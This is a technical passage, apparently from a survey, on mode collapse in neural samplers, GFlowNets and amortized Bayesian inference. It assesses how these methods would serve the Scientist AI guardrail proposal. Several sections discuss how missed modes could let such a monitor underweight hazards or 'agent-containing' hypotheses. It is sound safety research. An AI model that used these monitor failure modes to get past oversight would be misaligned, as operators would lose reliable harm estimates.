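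Replacing the Gaussian with a flow halved the forward-KL network's distance from the posterior but did not improve the reverse-KL network. Mittal and colleagues hypothesize that even when a flow can represent several modes, reverse-KL training "latches to a single one". This is consistent with the collapse that Soletskyi and colleagues observed in flows.

The reverse KL had a much larger lead in prediction on harder tasks. In nonlinear regression with 25 input features, the flow trained with the reverse KL had an error of 103, against 539 for the forward-KL flow and 832 for draws from the prior. In nonlinear classification with 25 features, accuracy was 75% with the reverse KL and 58% with the forward KL. Mittal and colleagues attribute the forward KL's weakness on such problems to averaging across modes. A forward-KL network can put much of its probability between good solutions, on parameters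 that predict badly.

The reverse KL also has a practical advantage, because networks can use it to train on real data, while the forward-KL method needs simulations from the assumed model. In one nonlinear regression test where the true process differed from the assumed one, the flows' errors were 8.6 with the forward KL and 0.12 with the reverse KL. Training on data from the true process reduced the reverse-KL error to 0.055.

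These prediction scores are weak evidence of whether a network averages over the posterior, however. Mittal and colleagues score each sampled hypothesis separately and then average the scores. For squared error, this average equals the error of the averaged prediction plus the variance among the samples' predictions. A network that preserves the posterior's spread therefore gets a worse score than one that returns the same good hypothesis every time. By this measure, plain optimization, which finds one best-fitting hypothesis, beats Langevin sampling on the mixture task (0.42 versus 0.45, where lower is better).

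The distances from the reference posterior are more relevant, and on the hard tasks they are poor for both objectives. In the 25-feature regression, the distance was 36.3 for the forward-KL flow and 36.0 for the reverse-KL flow, compared with 36.5 for draws from the prior. Mittal and colleagues call this measure a crude proxy, since the Markov chains may not have reached the posterior. Very different parameters of a nonlinear model can also make the same predictions. But the results provide no evidence that either network reproduced the posterior.

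### Samplers on targets with known modes

Tests on artificial targets don't rely on a doubtful reference, because the experimenter knows the weight of every mode. In *Beyond ELBOs* (2024), Blessing and colleagues compared many variational samplers and found that collapse is harder to avoid in higher dimensions. Later tests have checked more closely whether samplers get the weights right.

*Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) tested samplers on two Gaussian modes with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, varying the distance between the modes and the number of dimensions. Variational inference with a single Gaussian collapsed in every setting. With a normalizing flow, it collapsed unless the modes nearly touched and the dimension was low. Collapsed samplers gave the same wrong weight on each run, so repeating the runs did not reveal the error.

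Grenioux and colleagues also trained a flow on samples from the target, which amounts to minimizing the forward KL. When they used this flow as a starting point for reweighting, it could place weight on both modes even when the modes were far apart. This is good evidence that flows have the capacity to represent two modes and that reverse-KL training fails to use it. In a real problem, those samples would not be available.

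Many newer methods are *diffusion samplers*, which start from random noise and reach a hypothesis through many small random steps, each steered by a network. They are more flexible than flows, but training usually minimizes a mode-seeking divergence between distributions over entire paths. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) explains that if the sampler finds only a few modes early in training, the loss tends to reinforce them. The paper's remedy is to split training into smaller steps, each of which keeps the sampler close to its current state. GFlowNets trained only on their own samples can also reinforce the modes they find early, since their gradients are closely related to those of the reverse KL.

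In tests by Grenioux and colleagues, a learned diffusion sampler did fairly well on easy targets but got worse as distance and dimension increased together. A related method, which estimates each steering step by fresh simulation, did much better and outperformed the classical methods in high dimensions. Grenioux and colleagues suggest that the learned sampler suffered from mode collapse. They tuned both methods using true samples from the target, so these results are optimistic.

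*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) reports that learned samplers still often succeed on targets with several modes only if the network's design includes the target's *score*, the direction in which its log-probability rises fastest. Without the score, they can collapse severely. Diffusion samplers also don't provide the exact probability of their outputs, which makes it hard to correct the samples' weights afterwards.

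Another approach is to change the objective. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) trains a diffusion sampler on a close relative of the forward KL. Because it has no samples from the target, the method gives extra weight to generated points that the sampler produces too rarely. It outperformed other neural samplers on mixtures with up to 120 modes. But reweighting only helps with modes that some sample reaches. TMPO (Li and colleagues) has the same limit because it computes a forward KL within a small group of generated outputs, so a mode that no output in the group reaches adds nothing to the loss.

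Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, measures collapse by adding up the shortfall in each mode that gets less weight from the sampler than from the target. Flows trained with the reverse KL on a 16-dimensional target with eight modes reached only two of them and missed 78% to 87% of the weight.

Xu also trained a diffusion-type sampler on a target with 32 modes, and it failed in two ways. In five runs it reached a single mode and missed 57% of the weight. In two other runs, with a different limit on the size of the gradients inside the network's steering, it reached all 32 modes but weighted them so inaccurately that the shortfall was 56%. Xu doesn't claim that the gradient limit is a general cause. If all the hypotheses within a mode make the same prediction, a shortfall of 56% means an averaged probability can be wrong by up to 56 percentage points, even though the sampler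 found every mode.

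## GFlowNets: what zero loss guarantees and how training misses modes

Most of the samplers that collapsed in these tests learned only from their own output, and once a mode disappears from that output, little in training can bring it back. A *GFlowNet* (generative flow network) can also learn from examples from other sources. Bengio and colleagues name GFlowNets among the methods that could train Scientist AI's world model.

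### Building a theory step by step

A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of small choices. Suppose the objects are causal theories of the pump, drawn as graphs with arrows from causes to effects. The network starts with an empty graph and at each step either adds an arrow or stops. The graph it stops with is the finished theory, and the whole sequence of steps is a *trajectory*.

The designers supply a positive *reward* R(x) for every finished object x. When the target is a posterior, the reward is again the prior times the likelihood, which a computer can calculate for one theory at a time.

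The *forward policy*, written P_F, gives the probability of each possible next step. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory τ gives P_F(τ), the probability that the network builds an object by that trajectory. Usually, many trajectories lead to the same object. A graph with two arrows has two trajectories, depending on which arrow is added first, and a graph with ten arrows has 3,628,800. Summing the probabilities of all these trajectories at every training step would be infeasible.

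This is why a GFlowNet also has a *backward policy*, P_B, which starts from a finished object and gives the probability of each way of taking it apart. P_B divides the object's reward among the trajectories that lead to it, so training can check one trajectory at a time. Designers can fix P_B in advance, for instance by making every removal equally likely, or train it with the rest of the model. Finally, the GFlowNet learns a single number, Z, which estimates the total reward of all objects.

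The *trajectory balance* loss compares what the network sends along a trajectory with what the reward calls for:

$$L(\tau) = \left(\log \frac{Z\, P_F(\tau)}{R(x)\, P_B(\tau \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Suppose a two-arrow theory has a reward of 0.06 and Z is 0.20. An even backward policy assigns 0.03 of the reward to each of the two trajectories, so each needs a forward probability of 0.15. If the forward policy gives one of them only 0.10, its loss is (log(0.02/0.03))², or 0.16, and training raises its probability. Other GFlowNet losses apply the same kind of balance to single steps or parts of a trajectory.

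### Why zero loss means the posterior

If the loss is zero on every trajectory, then Z P_F(τ) = R(x) P_B(τ | x) for all of them. Now add up this equation over every trajectory that ends in the same object x. The left-hand side becomes Z times q(x), the total probability that the network produces x. On the right, the backward probabilities add up to 1, which leaves the reward:

$$Z\, q(x) = R(x)$$

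Summing over all objects gives Z = Σ R(x), because the q(x) sum to 1. The network therefore produces each object with probability R(x)/Σ R(x). When the reward is prior times likelihood, Z is the evidence p(D) and q is the posterior. For the pump's original three theories, Z would be 0.20.

This guarantee holds however many modes the target has and however far apart they are. But the proof assumes zero loss on every trajectory. With ten variables there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs, most of them reachable by many trajectories, so a training run can visit only a tiny fraction of the trajectories.

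### How 40% of the posterior can go missing

Suppose there are only two theories, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and one trajectory leads to each. The correct solution has Z = 1 and forward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. But a network that always builds the first theory and has learned Z = 0.6 also has a loss of (log(0.6 × 1/0.6))² = 0 on that trajectory. Its loss is therefore zero on everything it samples, even though it never samples the second theory, which holds 40% of the posterior.

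Comparing Z with its correct value would reveal the problem. If Z were held at 1, the first trajectory would have a loss of 0.26. But the correct value is the evidence, the sum that nobody can compute.

In practice, a network rarely gives any trajectory a probability of exactly zero. If it builds the second theory once in a million attempts, the loss on that trajectory is about 180, but the average loss over the network's own samples is 0.00018. After a million samples, there is still a 37% chance that the network has never built the second theory.

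*GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) explains this behavior by proving a link to the reverse KL. When a GFlowNet trains on-policy, meaning only on trajectories it currently generates, the expected gradient of the trajectory balance loss for the forward policy is twice the gradient of the reverse KL between distributions over whole trajectories. An on-policy GFlowNet is therefore as mode-seeking as the variational methods that minimize the reverse KL directly.

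They also show that the update to log Z is equivalent to a running average that other methods use to reduce gradient noise. With the policies held fixed, that average settles at the ELBO. In the example, the sampler covers 60% of the posterior and the ELBO is log 0.6, so the expected value of Z is 0.6.

### What off-policy data change

*Off-policy* training adds trajectories from other sources, such as a flattened version of the forward policy, an older version of the network or a list of known theories. The backward policy can remove a known theory's arrows one at a time, and the reversed sequence serves as a training trajectory.

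Suppose half of the training trajectories in the example now lead to the second theory. Zero loss on both requires Z P_F = 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. Since the forward probabilities sum to 1, the only solution is the correct one, with Z = 1 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A 90/10 split of the trajectories has the same solution. The proportions affect how fast the network trains and what kind of errors remain, but they don't change the optimum as long as both trajectories keep appearing and the network can represent the solution.

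Methods that minimize the reverse KL directly can't use such data as freely, because they have to weight each trajectory by how often the network would produce it, divided by how often it appears in the data. If the second theory makes up half of the data but the network builds it once in a million attempts, its weight is 0.000002, which almost cancels the benefit of having found it. These weights can also make the gradient very noisy. Trajectory balance doesn't need them, and Whitammer and colleagues report that exploratory off-policy sampling helped in their experiments, especially on targets with many modes.

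Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, work out when a small loss is good evidence of accurate sampling. For trajectory balance, their bound can be written as

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{C\,\bar L}$$

where L̄ is the average loss on the training trajectories. The factor c, at most 2, measures how far the forward trajectory distribution is from the one defined by the reward and the backward policy. To find the coverage factor C, one takes each trajectory's share of this mismatch, divides it by the trajectory's share of the training data, and keeps the largest ratio. If training never visits some trajectory on which the two distributions differ, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

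In the example with two theories, c is 0.8 and each trajectory has half of the mismatch. With on-policy data, C is 500,000 and the average loss L̄ is 0.00018, which gives a bound of 7.6 nats. If half of the data come from the second theory, C is 1 and L̄ is 90, which gives the same bound. The true value is 5.4 nats in both cases because the network is the same, even though its average loss looks excellent on the first data set and terrible on the second.

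Hu and colleagues also prove that, if coverage is uniformly good and standard smoothness assumptions hold, the expected sum of the two divergences shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T training steps, down to a floor that depends on what the network can represent. Such coverage is hard to get, however. Tristan Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), instead bounds the sampling error by the largest error on any complete trajectory, but Deleu concedes that such bounds are often impractical for measuring how close a trained network is to its target.

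Off-policy training can also cause problems. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Lazar Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024) were surprised to find that GFlowNets are sensitive to off-policy training, although the reward that a network implicitly learns held up well when the training distribution changed. A common exploration method, *ε-greedy*, replaces a small fraction ε of the network's choices with random ones. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example with ring-shaped modes in which ε-greedy may keep drawing samples from a region that the network has already learned, so that other probable regions remain misrepresented.

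### A chain with a reward at each end

Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025), in *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, built a simple environment in which on-policy training stalls. It is a chain of 100 states, and at each state the network either stops or moves to the next. Stopping at the first or last state earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1. The rewards add up to 300, so a correct sampler stops at the first state about 34% of the time and at the last equally often.

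An untrained policy that moves on with probability one half reaches the end about once in 10³⁰ attempts. It soon finds the reward at the first state and learns to stop there more often, which makes the rest of the chain harder to reach. In the experiment, on-policy training first reached the last state after about 190,000 trajectories and had not converged after 200,000. Malek and colleagues report that ε-greedy exploration and sampling at a higher temperature were not enough to fix this.

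Training can cross such a gap in 190,000 attempts because the middle states have small but nonzero rewards, so the loss gradually pushes some probability out along the chain. If the network learned the first 99 states perfectly, it would stop at the first about half the time and at the 99th, one step from the last state, about once in 200 attempts. Much smaller middle rewards would have made this path much harder to follow.

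### Auxiliary agents

The remedy in the same paper is to train a second GFlowNet to find trajectories on which the main one has a high loss. In each round, both networks generate trajectories. The second network's reward is the ordinary reward plus a constant times the main network's loss on the second network's trajectory, so it tends to generate objects with a high reward or a high loss. The main network then trains on both sets with the original reward, so its target is unchanged.

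Malek and colleagues tested this on grids with high rewards near the corners and very low rewards in between. They also tried an older kind of auxiliary agent, which gets extra reward for novelty. Their error scores appear to be averages per grid cell. The table converts them into the share of probability that the trained network puts in the wrong place.

| Grid | On-policy | Novelty-guided agent | Loss-guided agent |
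|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 75% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 128 × 128 | 75% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 | 85% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 | 94% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

A sampler that covers only one of the four equal modes at the corners of a square misplaces 75% of the probability. On a four-dimensional grid, which has 16 corners, covering only one misplaces 94%. On-policy training apparently learned one corner and stayed there on most of these grids, judging by its error. Adding either auxiliary agent removed most of that error. On-policy training worked well without an auxiliary agent on the smallest grid, where the distances are short.

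Loss guidance did better than novelty guidance on sequences with a regular structure, in this case strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. For strings of 48 brackets, the total probability of valid strings was off by 0.99 with on-policy training and with the novelty-guided agent, but by 0.05 with the loss-guided one. Malek and colleagues suggest that the main network can handle some strings it has never seen because it has learned the general pattern. A novelty-guided agent keeps visiting these strings, while a loss-guided agent can skip them.

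String length doesn't reliably predict when on-policy training fails. It did badly on strings of 16 brackets (error 0.92) but succeeded on strings of 24 (error 0.01). The 48-bracket result measures only the combined probability of all valid strings, so the network could still heavily favor some of them over others.

Like the network it helps, the loss-guided agent can miss remote regions. The program can compute a loss only for trajectories that one of the two networks generates, so the loss stays unknown in a region if neither network reaches it and nothing they have learned elsewhere leads them toward it.

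### Replay and sequential Monte Carlo

Another way to avoid losing modes is *replay*, which stores earlier samples and trains on them again. How much this helps depends on which samples the program picks to replay. In the example with two theories, a chance sample of the second theory would be one stored entry among a million, and uniform replay would hardly ever use it.

Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, choose which stored samples to replay using *importance weights*. An object's weight is its reward divided by the network's probability of producing it. In the example, the first theory's weight is 0.6/1 and the second's is 0.4/0.000001, or 400,000, so a single sample of the second theory would dominate the replayed data. Extreme weights can make training unstable, so the method flattens them just enough to keep the effective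 number of samples from falling below a minimum.

They combine replay with *sequential Monte Carlo*, an older method that moves a group of samples toward the target together. It starts with many equally weighted unfinished samples, called particles. The trained network extends each particle by one step. The program then updates the weights using a second learned function, which estimates how much of the target's probability passes through each particle. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program copies those and discards many of the others. After the last step, the weighted particles approximate the target. The backward policy supplies trajectories for these final samples, and the network trains on them along with its own trajectories.

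Choi and colleagues tested mainly diffusion samplers, trained with the trajectory balance loss. One target was a mixture of 40 Gaussian modes in five dimensions. The table shows an upper bound on the log-evidence, where lower is better. The bound becomes very large when the sampler gives little probability to regions where the target has a lot.

| Replay | Without sequential Monte Carlo | With sequential Monte Carlo |
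|---|---|---|
| None | 3,157 | 30 |
| Uniform | 3,267 | 5,063 |
| Favoring high reward | 2,413 | 3,038 |
| Favoring high loss | 2,488 | not applicable |
| By importance weight | 1,183 | 2.3 |

Replay without sequential Monte Carlo helps only moderately at best, presumably because it can't return samples from modes that the network never found. Uniform replay even removes the gain from sequential Monte Carlo, though its results varied enormously between runs. Combining sequential Monte Carlo with the right kind of replay lowers the score from over 3,000 to 2.3. Yet the ELBO is higher for the collapsed on-policy sampler (−5.2) than for the combination (−11.5).

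The gains are smaller on some other targets. One test used a 40-mode mixture in 50 dimensions and let every method use the target's gradient. On-policy training had a distance from the target of 3,904. Each of the four kinds of replay increased that distance when used alone, and the combination reduced it by only about 8%. On another 50-dimensional mixture, a competing method did clearly better than the combination. Choi and colleagues leave Bayesian posteriors over the parameters of statistical models to future work.

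### Posteriors over causal graphs

Causal graphs are closer to what Scientist AI would need, and in 2022 Deleu and colleagues introduced GFlowNets for inferring them. Five variables allow only about 29,000 possible graphs, so a computer can list them all and calculate the exact posterior. Adding up the probabilities of all graphs that contain a given arrow gives that arrow's *edge marginal*. Comparing a GFlowNet's samples with these exact values directly tests whether it averages correctly over graphs, at least for questions about single arrows. The test is less informative about combinations of arrows, which can be wrong even if every marginal is right.

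Malek and colleagues describe the earlier results of Deleu and colleagues as strong, but their own results are weaker. They simulated data from random graphs with 5 to 13 variables and measured how well each GFlowNet's arrow probabilities separated the true arrows from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 13 variables, on-policy training scored 0.56, the novelty-guided agent 0.55 and the loss-guided agent 0.57. They report a clear advantage for loss guidance from nine variables upward, but most of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

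These scores provide little evidence for or against mode collapse, because they use the one graph that generated the data as the reference. If the data can't distinguish "heat causes wear" from "wear causes heat", and the prior treats them alike, a correct posterior gives each direction the same weight. A collapsed sampler that happened to choose the right direction would score better than that posterior. Low scores may therefore result from poor training or from data that leave many graphs possible.

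The evidence is firmer that GFlowNets can learn a whole distribution on small problems. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance learned to sample sets and multisets accurately. Two altered versions found many more high-reward objects but sampled them in the wrong proportions, so counting the modes found during training can be misleading.

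### Targets that the network cannot represent

Exploration doesn't help if the network can't represent the right probabilities. GFlowNets that build graphs often use *graph neural networks*, which describe each point in a graph by repeatedly combining information from its neighbors. Such a network can compute the same description for two places where an arrow or link could be added, even though the additions lead to different graphs. The forward policy then has to give both the same probability.

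da Silva and colleagues constructed cases where two such choices led to rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The standard network sampled each half the time, however long it trained, and so put 40% of the probability in the wrong place. They fixed this by also giving the forward policy a description of the graph that each choice would produce. This *look-ahead* version learned the right proportions. They also prove that the standard network has no such limit when all the objects are trees, which are graphs without loops, and the network builds them by adding one link at a time.

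This failure is visible during training because, with equal probabilities for rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, no value of Z brings the average loss below about 1.2. In the example with rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the loss on visited trajectories is zero, so it does not reveal the failure.

The effect of an error also depends on where in the trajectory it occurs. da Silva and colleagues analyze a network that is correct except that one early step sends too much probability into a branch. If the excess equals a quarter of the correct total reward, and the branch should contain 10% of the posterior, then at least 18% of the final probability is misplaced. An equally large excess near the end of a trajectory can do less damage because it affects fewer objects. They used this analysis to reweight the loss on individual steps, which sped up training on two of four tasks and made little difference on the other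 two.

### Theories that nobody has found

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the exploration problem in their 2025 proposal. They compare training to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A mapmaker can guess from known terrain where other mountains might be, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every point. They accept that a network may give too little probability to a good theory it has never generated, much as scientists can overlook a better theory until somebody proposes it.

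Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system all existing human theories as hypotheses and evaluating each by its prior and likelihood. This suits GFlowNets because the backward policy can turn any known theory into training trajectories. In the example with two theories, if the missing one is in the literature, adding it immediately exposes the loss of 180. They say this only prevents the system from neglecting theories people have already proposed. This is a serious gap for a guardrail, since the harms of a new kind of AI system may depend on mechanisms nobody has described.

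They treat small errors around a known mode as a separate, easier problem. Standard methods can estimate the uncertainty in the network's probabilities, and operators can then set a more cautious threshold for blocking actions. But these estimates depend on the regions that training has reached, so a cautious threshold offers little protection against a mode that training missed entirely.

When a network misses modes, the proposal's claim that more computing power brings the system closer to the exact posterior depends largely on how the system uses the extra computation. Ten million more samples will almost certainly find a missing theory that the network builds once in a million attempts, but no realistic number of the network's own samples is enough if the chance is one in 10³⁰, as at the start of the chain. The experiments with auxiliary agents and sequential Monte Carlo support the narrower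 claim that extra computation helps when it is used to find trajectories the network would otherwise miss.

It is also unclear whether the remedies would carry over from the short, narrow theories tried so far to long theories in natural language. Most of the tests above use targets whose modes the experimenters placed themselves. A space of scientific theories is vastly larger, and the reward is harder to calculate, because the likelihood of a theory that covers only part of the world may itself require an approximate average.

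When training misses modes, honest theories also dilute agent-containing hypotheses less. Suppose an agent-containing hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1%, and training finds only it and honest theories with a combined probability of 19%. If the network reproduces their relative weights, it gives the agent-containing hypothesis a probability of 1/20, or 5%. The loss can still be zero on everything the network visits, with a learned Z that is one fifth of the true evidence.

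## Networks trained to output the posterior or the average directly

A GFlowNet can miss a hypothesis because training scores only hypotheses that have already been generated. This problem disappears when researchers can draw hypotheses from the prior and simulate the data each would produce. Every hypothesis then appears in the training data in proportion to its prior probability, and the network only has to learn which hypotheses go with which data.

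### Ten thousand simulated pumps

Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 pumps. They draw each pump's fault from the prior, simulate its log, and then simulate a night at full speed. With the probabilities for the three original theories, the counts would be roughly these:

| Fault | Simulated pumps | Pumps with the observed log | Of these, damaged at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage dips | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
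| Worn bearing | 3,000 | 900 | 540 |
| Software fault | 2,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 650 |

Among the 2,000 simulated pumps with the observed log, the three faults have shares of 50%, 45% and 5%, which are their posterior probabilities. Damage occurs in 650 of the 2,000, so its posterior predictive probability is 32.5%. The engineers can find both by counting because many simulations share the same log. With realistic logs, hardly any two simulations match exactly, so the engineers train a network to generalize from similar ones.

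In *neural posterior estimation*, the network takes a log as input and outputs a probability for each fault. Its loss is −log *q*(*h* | *D*), where *D* is the log and *h* is the fault the simulator used to generate it. Mittal and colleagues show that minimizing this loss minimizes the forward KL, averaged over simulated data sets. Training doesn't require samples from the posterior, because drawing a hypothesis and then its data gives pairs with the same distribution as drawing the data first and then a hypothesis from the posterior. This holds only if the data come from the assumed model.

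The output is still a distribution over hypotheses, so the user has to average over it. A *prior-data fitted network* skips that step. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) train one by simulating a data set, hiding one outcome *y*, and having the network predict *y* from the remaining data *D* and the question *x*. The loss is −log *q*(*y* | *x*, *D*).

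### Why the best prediction is the average

Consider all the simulated cases that share one data set *D* and one question *x*. As in the table, their hypotheses follow the posterior, so the hidden outcomes follow the posterior predictive *p*(*y* | *x*, *D*). The average loss over these cases is

$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x, D)\,\log q(y \mid x, D) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here *H*(*p*) is the entropy of *p*, which doesn't depend on the network. If the network can represent the posterior predictive, the loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs it, which makes the KL zero.

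For the pump, an answer of 0.325 has an average loss of 0.63 nats. A network that had collapsed onto the voltage-dip hypothesis would answer 0.02 and have an average loss of 1.29 nats, so training directly penalizes collapse. The trained network averages over hypotheses in a single pass, without sampling one. At the optimum, the ε bound on an agent's influence therefore applies to every answer.

The penalty is much smaller for rare hazards. If the correct risk is 1% and the network outputs 0.1%, the loss rises by only 0.014 nats, and only on questions where that hazard matters. A network with a very low average loss can therefore underestimate the risk of a rare catastrophe tenfold.

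An average also contains less information than a posterior. The cautious rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* needs each theory's probability and estimate of harm, which can't be recovered from the average of 0.325. Separate averages also don't show which harms occur together. If two pumps share the same unknown fault, the chance that a full-speed run damages both is 20%, but multiplying their separate risks gives 11%. To get the right figure, the operators would have to ask for the probability that the second pump is damaged given that the first is (62%), and multiply it by 0.325.

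### How closely trained networks match exact inference

Müller and colleagues first tested their method on *Gaussian processes*, priors over curves for which a formula gives the exact posterior predictive. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. Its loss stayed close to the optimum on data sets of up to 2,000 points, and the gap shrank with training on more simulated data sets. The network outputs a histogram over possible values, so it can represent an average with several peaks.

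In a harder test, the process's settings, such as how smooth the curves are, were unknown. No formula gives the exact average in that case, but log loss can still rank the methods by their distance from it, because the loss equals that distance plus a constant. The network came closer to the exact average than a standard method that uses only the most probable settings, and closer than NUTS, a Markov chain method that averages over many settings. It was more than 200 times faster than the standard method and at least 1,000 times faster than NUTS.

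This is good evidence that the network averages over the settings. If it had used only one group of settings for each data set, its loss should have been about as high as the first method's.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports similar agreement with exact Bayesian inference on a different problem, in which a transformer estimates many unknown quantities that share an unknown distribution. With only 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions, the exact Bayesian answer is easy to compute. The transformer's distance from that answer was small compared with the error of exact inference itself. The test used candidates on which exact inference performs fairly badly, so the transformer did not match it just because the problem was easy.

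*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) trained a ten-layer transformer on tasks drawn from a prior with several components. The transformer approximated the exact Bayesian predictions in varied settings, but less well when the problem had more dimensions or the prior had more components. A prior over scientific theories would have far more dimensions and components.

Networks that output whole posteriors also do well on fairly simple models. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) combined a transformer with a type of normalizing flow in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* They tested it on generalized linear models, which extend ordinary regression, and latent factor models, which explain many measurements by a few hidden causes. On real data sets, the network's posterior samples were similar in quality to those from leading Markov chain or variational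 methods. Mittal and colleagues measured how far networks' outputs were from the exact posterior for the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, using a divergence that combines the forward and reverse KL. One network trained with forward KL scored 0.018, compared with 44 for the prior.

### Overconfident posteriors

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, found that neural posterior estimation can produce posteriors that are too narrow, even though the forward KL is mass-covering and might be expected to make them too wide. They examined *credible regions*, the smallest regions that hold a given share of the posterior, such as 95%. Over many simulated cases, a 95% region should contain the true parameters about 95% of the time.

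Every method tested on seven benchmarks could produce overconfident regions, which contained the true parameters too rarely. The benchmarks included models of an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, and gravitational waves. One of the methods, *neural ratio estimation*, trains a classifier to distinguish matching pairs of parameters and data from shuffled ones. For a worn bearing and the observed log, the ideal classifier outputs 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the prior of 0.3 by 1.5 gives the posterior of 0.45.

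One likely cause is a limited number of simulations. Each simulated log has only one true fault, so a network that memorizes its training set can give that fault a probability near 1 and reach a loss near zero. The exact posterior for the pump has a higher average loss, 0.86 nats. The forward KL favors the exact posterior only when training averages over enough fresh simulations. Müller and colleagues generate new data sets throughout training, which leaves little to memorize, but many scientific simulators are too slow for that.

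Hermans and colleagues found that averaging the posteriors of several networks tends to make the regions more reliable. If one network has collapsed onto voltage dips and another onto the worn bearing, their average includes both. Averaging doesn't recover a mode that all the networks miss, as the collapsed flows did in the tests by Grenioux and colleagues.

We can't tell from the results of Hermans and colleagues how often mode collapse made the regions too small. A region can be too small because the network missed an entire mode or because it made every mode too narrow. Making the modes too narrow is probably less dangerous for a guardrail, since every kind of explanation still has some weight.

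*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which includes this study as a chapter, calls perfect posteriors unfeasible and recommends avoiding overconfidence as far as possible. It argues that science advances by ruling out hypotheses, so wrongly excluding a true one does more damage than failing to exclude a false one. Bengio fears missing modes more than spurious hypotheses for a similar reason.

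### Data unlike the simulations

The proof that log loss leads to the average covers only data that the simulator can produce. Suppose the pump stopped because the basement flooded, which is not one of the simulated faults. Exact inference would still divide all the probability among voltage dips, the worn bearing and the software fault. A trained network may do worse than exact inference, because the loss never constrained its output on logs from unsimulated faults.

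Mittal and colleagues trained networks entirely on simulated data, then tested them on real regression and classification tasks. The table shows results for transformers that output a flow. Lower regression error and higher accuracy are better.

| Training | Linear regression error | Nonlinear regression error | Linear classification accuracy | Nonlinear classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
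| Draws from the prior | 23.5 | 209 | 50% | 51% |
| Forward KL | 9.6 | 84 | 68% | 62% |
| Reverse KL | 7.5 | 8.8 | 73% | 78% |

The networks learned something that transfers to real data, but neural posterior estimation (the forward-KL row) did far worse than the reverse KL on nonlinear regression. The forward-KL networks were also much worse on simulated nonlinear tasks, so unfamiliar data can't fully explain the gap. These are also prediction scores, so they measure how useful the networks are more than how closely they match the posterior.

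A dataset can also be unfamiliar because it has more observations than those used in training. For this case, the theory in *Universal priors* assumes that the transformer follows an *α-posterior*, the distribution obtained by raising the likelihood to a power α before applying Bayes' rule. If α is below 1, the data have less weight than in the exact posterior, and the answers stay closer to the prior.

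### The Predictor and the Explainer

No simulator covers all of science and human affairs, so the 2026 Scientist AI design uses a fixed collection of records as training data. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for this training but no finished algorithm. The main requirement is that the loss must be zero at the exact posterior and positive everywhere else.

The design works with statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code that are either true or false. Before training, a separate process labels each record as a fact or as something that somebody said. If a technician writes "the bearing is fine", the only recorded fact is that the technician wrote this. The claim that the bearing is fine remains a hidden, or *latent*, statement. If the technician would write the note 90% of the time when the bearing is fine and 30% of the time when it is worn, the note lowers the probability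 of a worn bearing from 45% to 21%. Accepting the note as fact would lower that probability to zero.

The Predictor, written *Q*, assigns probabilities to statements. The Explainer, a second trained network, proposes latent statements that may help to answer a question. During training, these proposals let the Predictor learn about causes not stated directly in any record. When a record contains a claim, the proposals must include a statement about whether the claim is true.

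When the Predictor answers a question with the Explainer's help, the Explainer proposes a set of statements. The Predictor samples whether each is true, then answers assuming those truth values. Repeating this and averaging the answers approximates the sum over hypotheses. Twenty statements have more than a million combinations of truth values, so the system samples combinations instead of listing them all.

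### What a narrow Explainer can change

A Predictor is *coherent* if all its answers are conditional probabilities from one joint distribution. For a coherent Predictor and any statement *z*, the law of total probability gives

$$Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z) + Q(\neg z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, \neg z) = Q(y \mid x)$$

because the two products are the probabilities of "*y* and *z*" and "*y* and not *z*". If *z* is "the bearing is worn", the left-hand side is 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.10, or 0.325. If *z* is "the voltage dips", it is 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.63, again 0.325. An irrelevant statement also gives 0.325, and repeating the step extends the result to any number of statements.

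The Explainer therefore can't bias a coherent Predictor by choosing which statements to propose. If it proposes "the bearing is worn" ten times in a row, the Predictor still samples afresh each time whether the statement is true, and the average still approaches 0.325. A GFlowNet differs in an important way, because how often it outputs a theory is that theory's weight.

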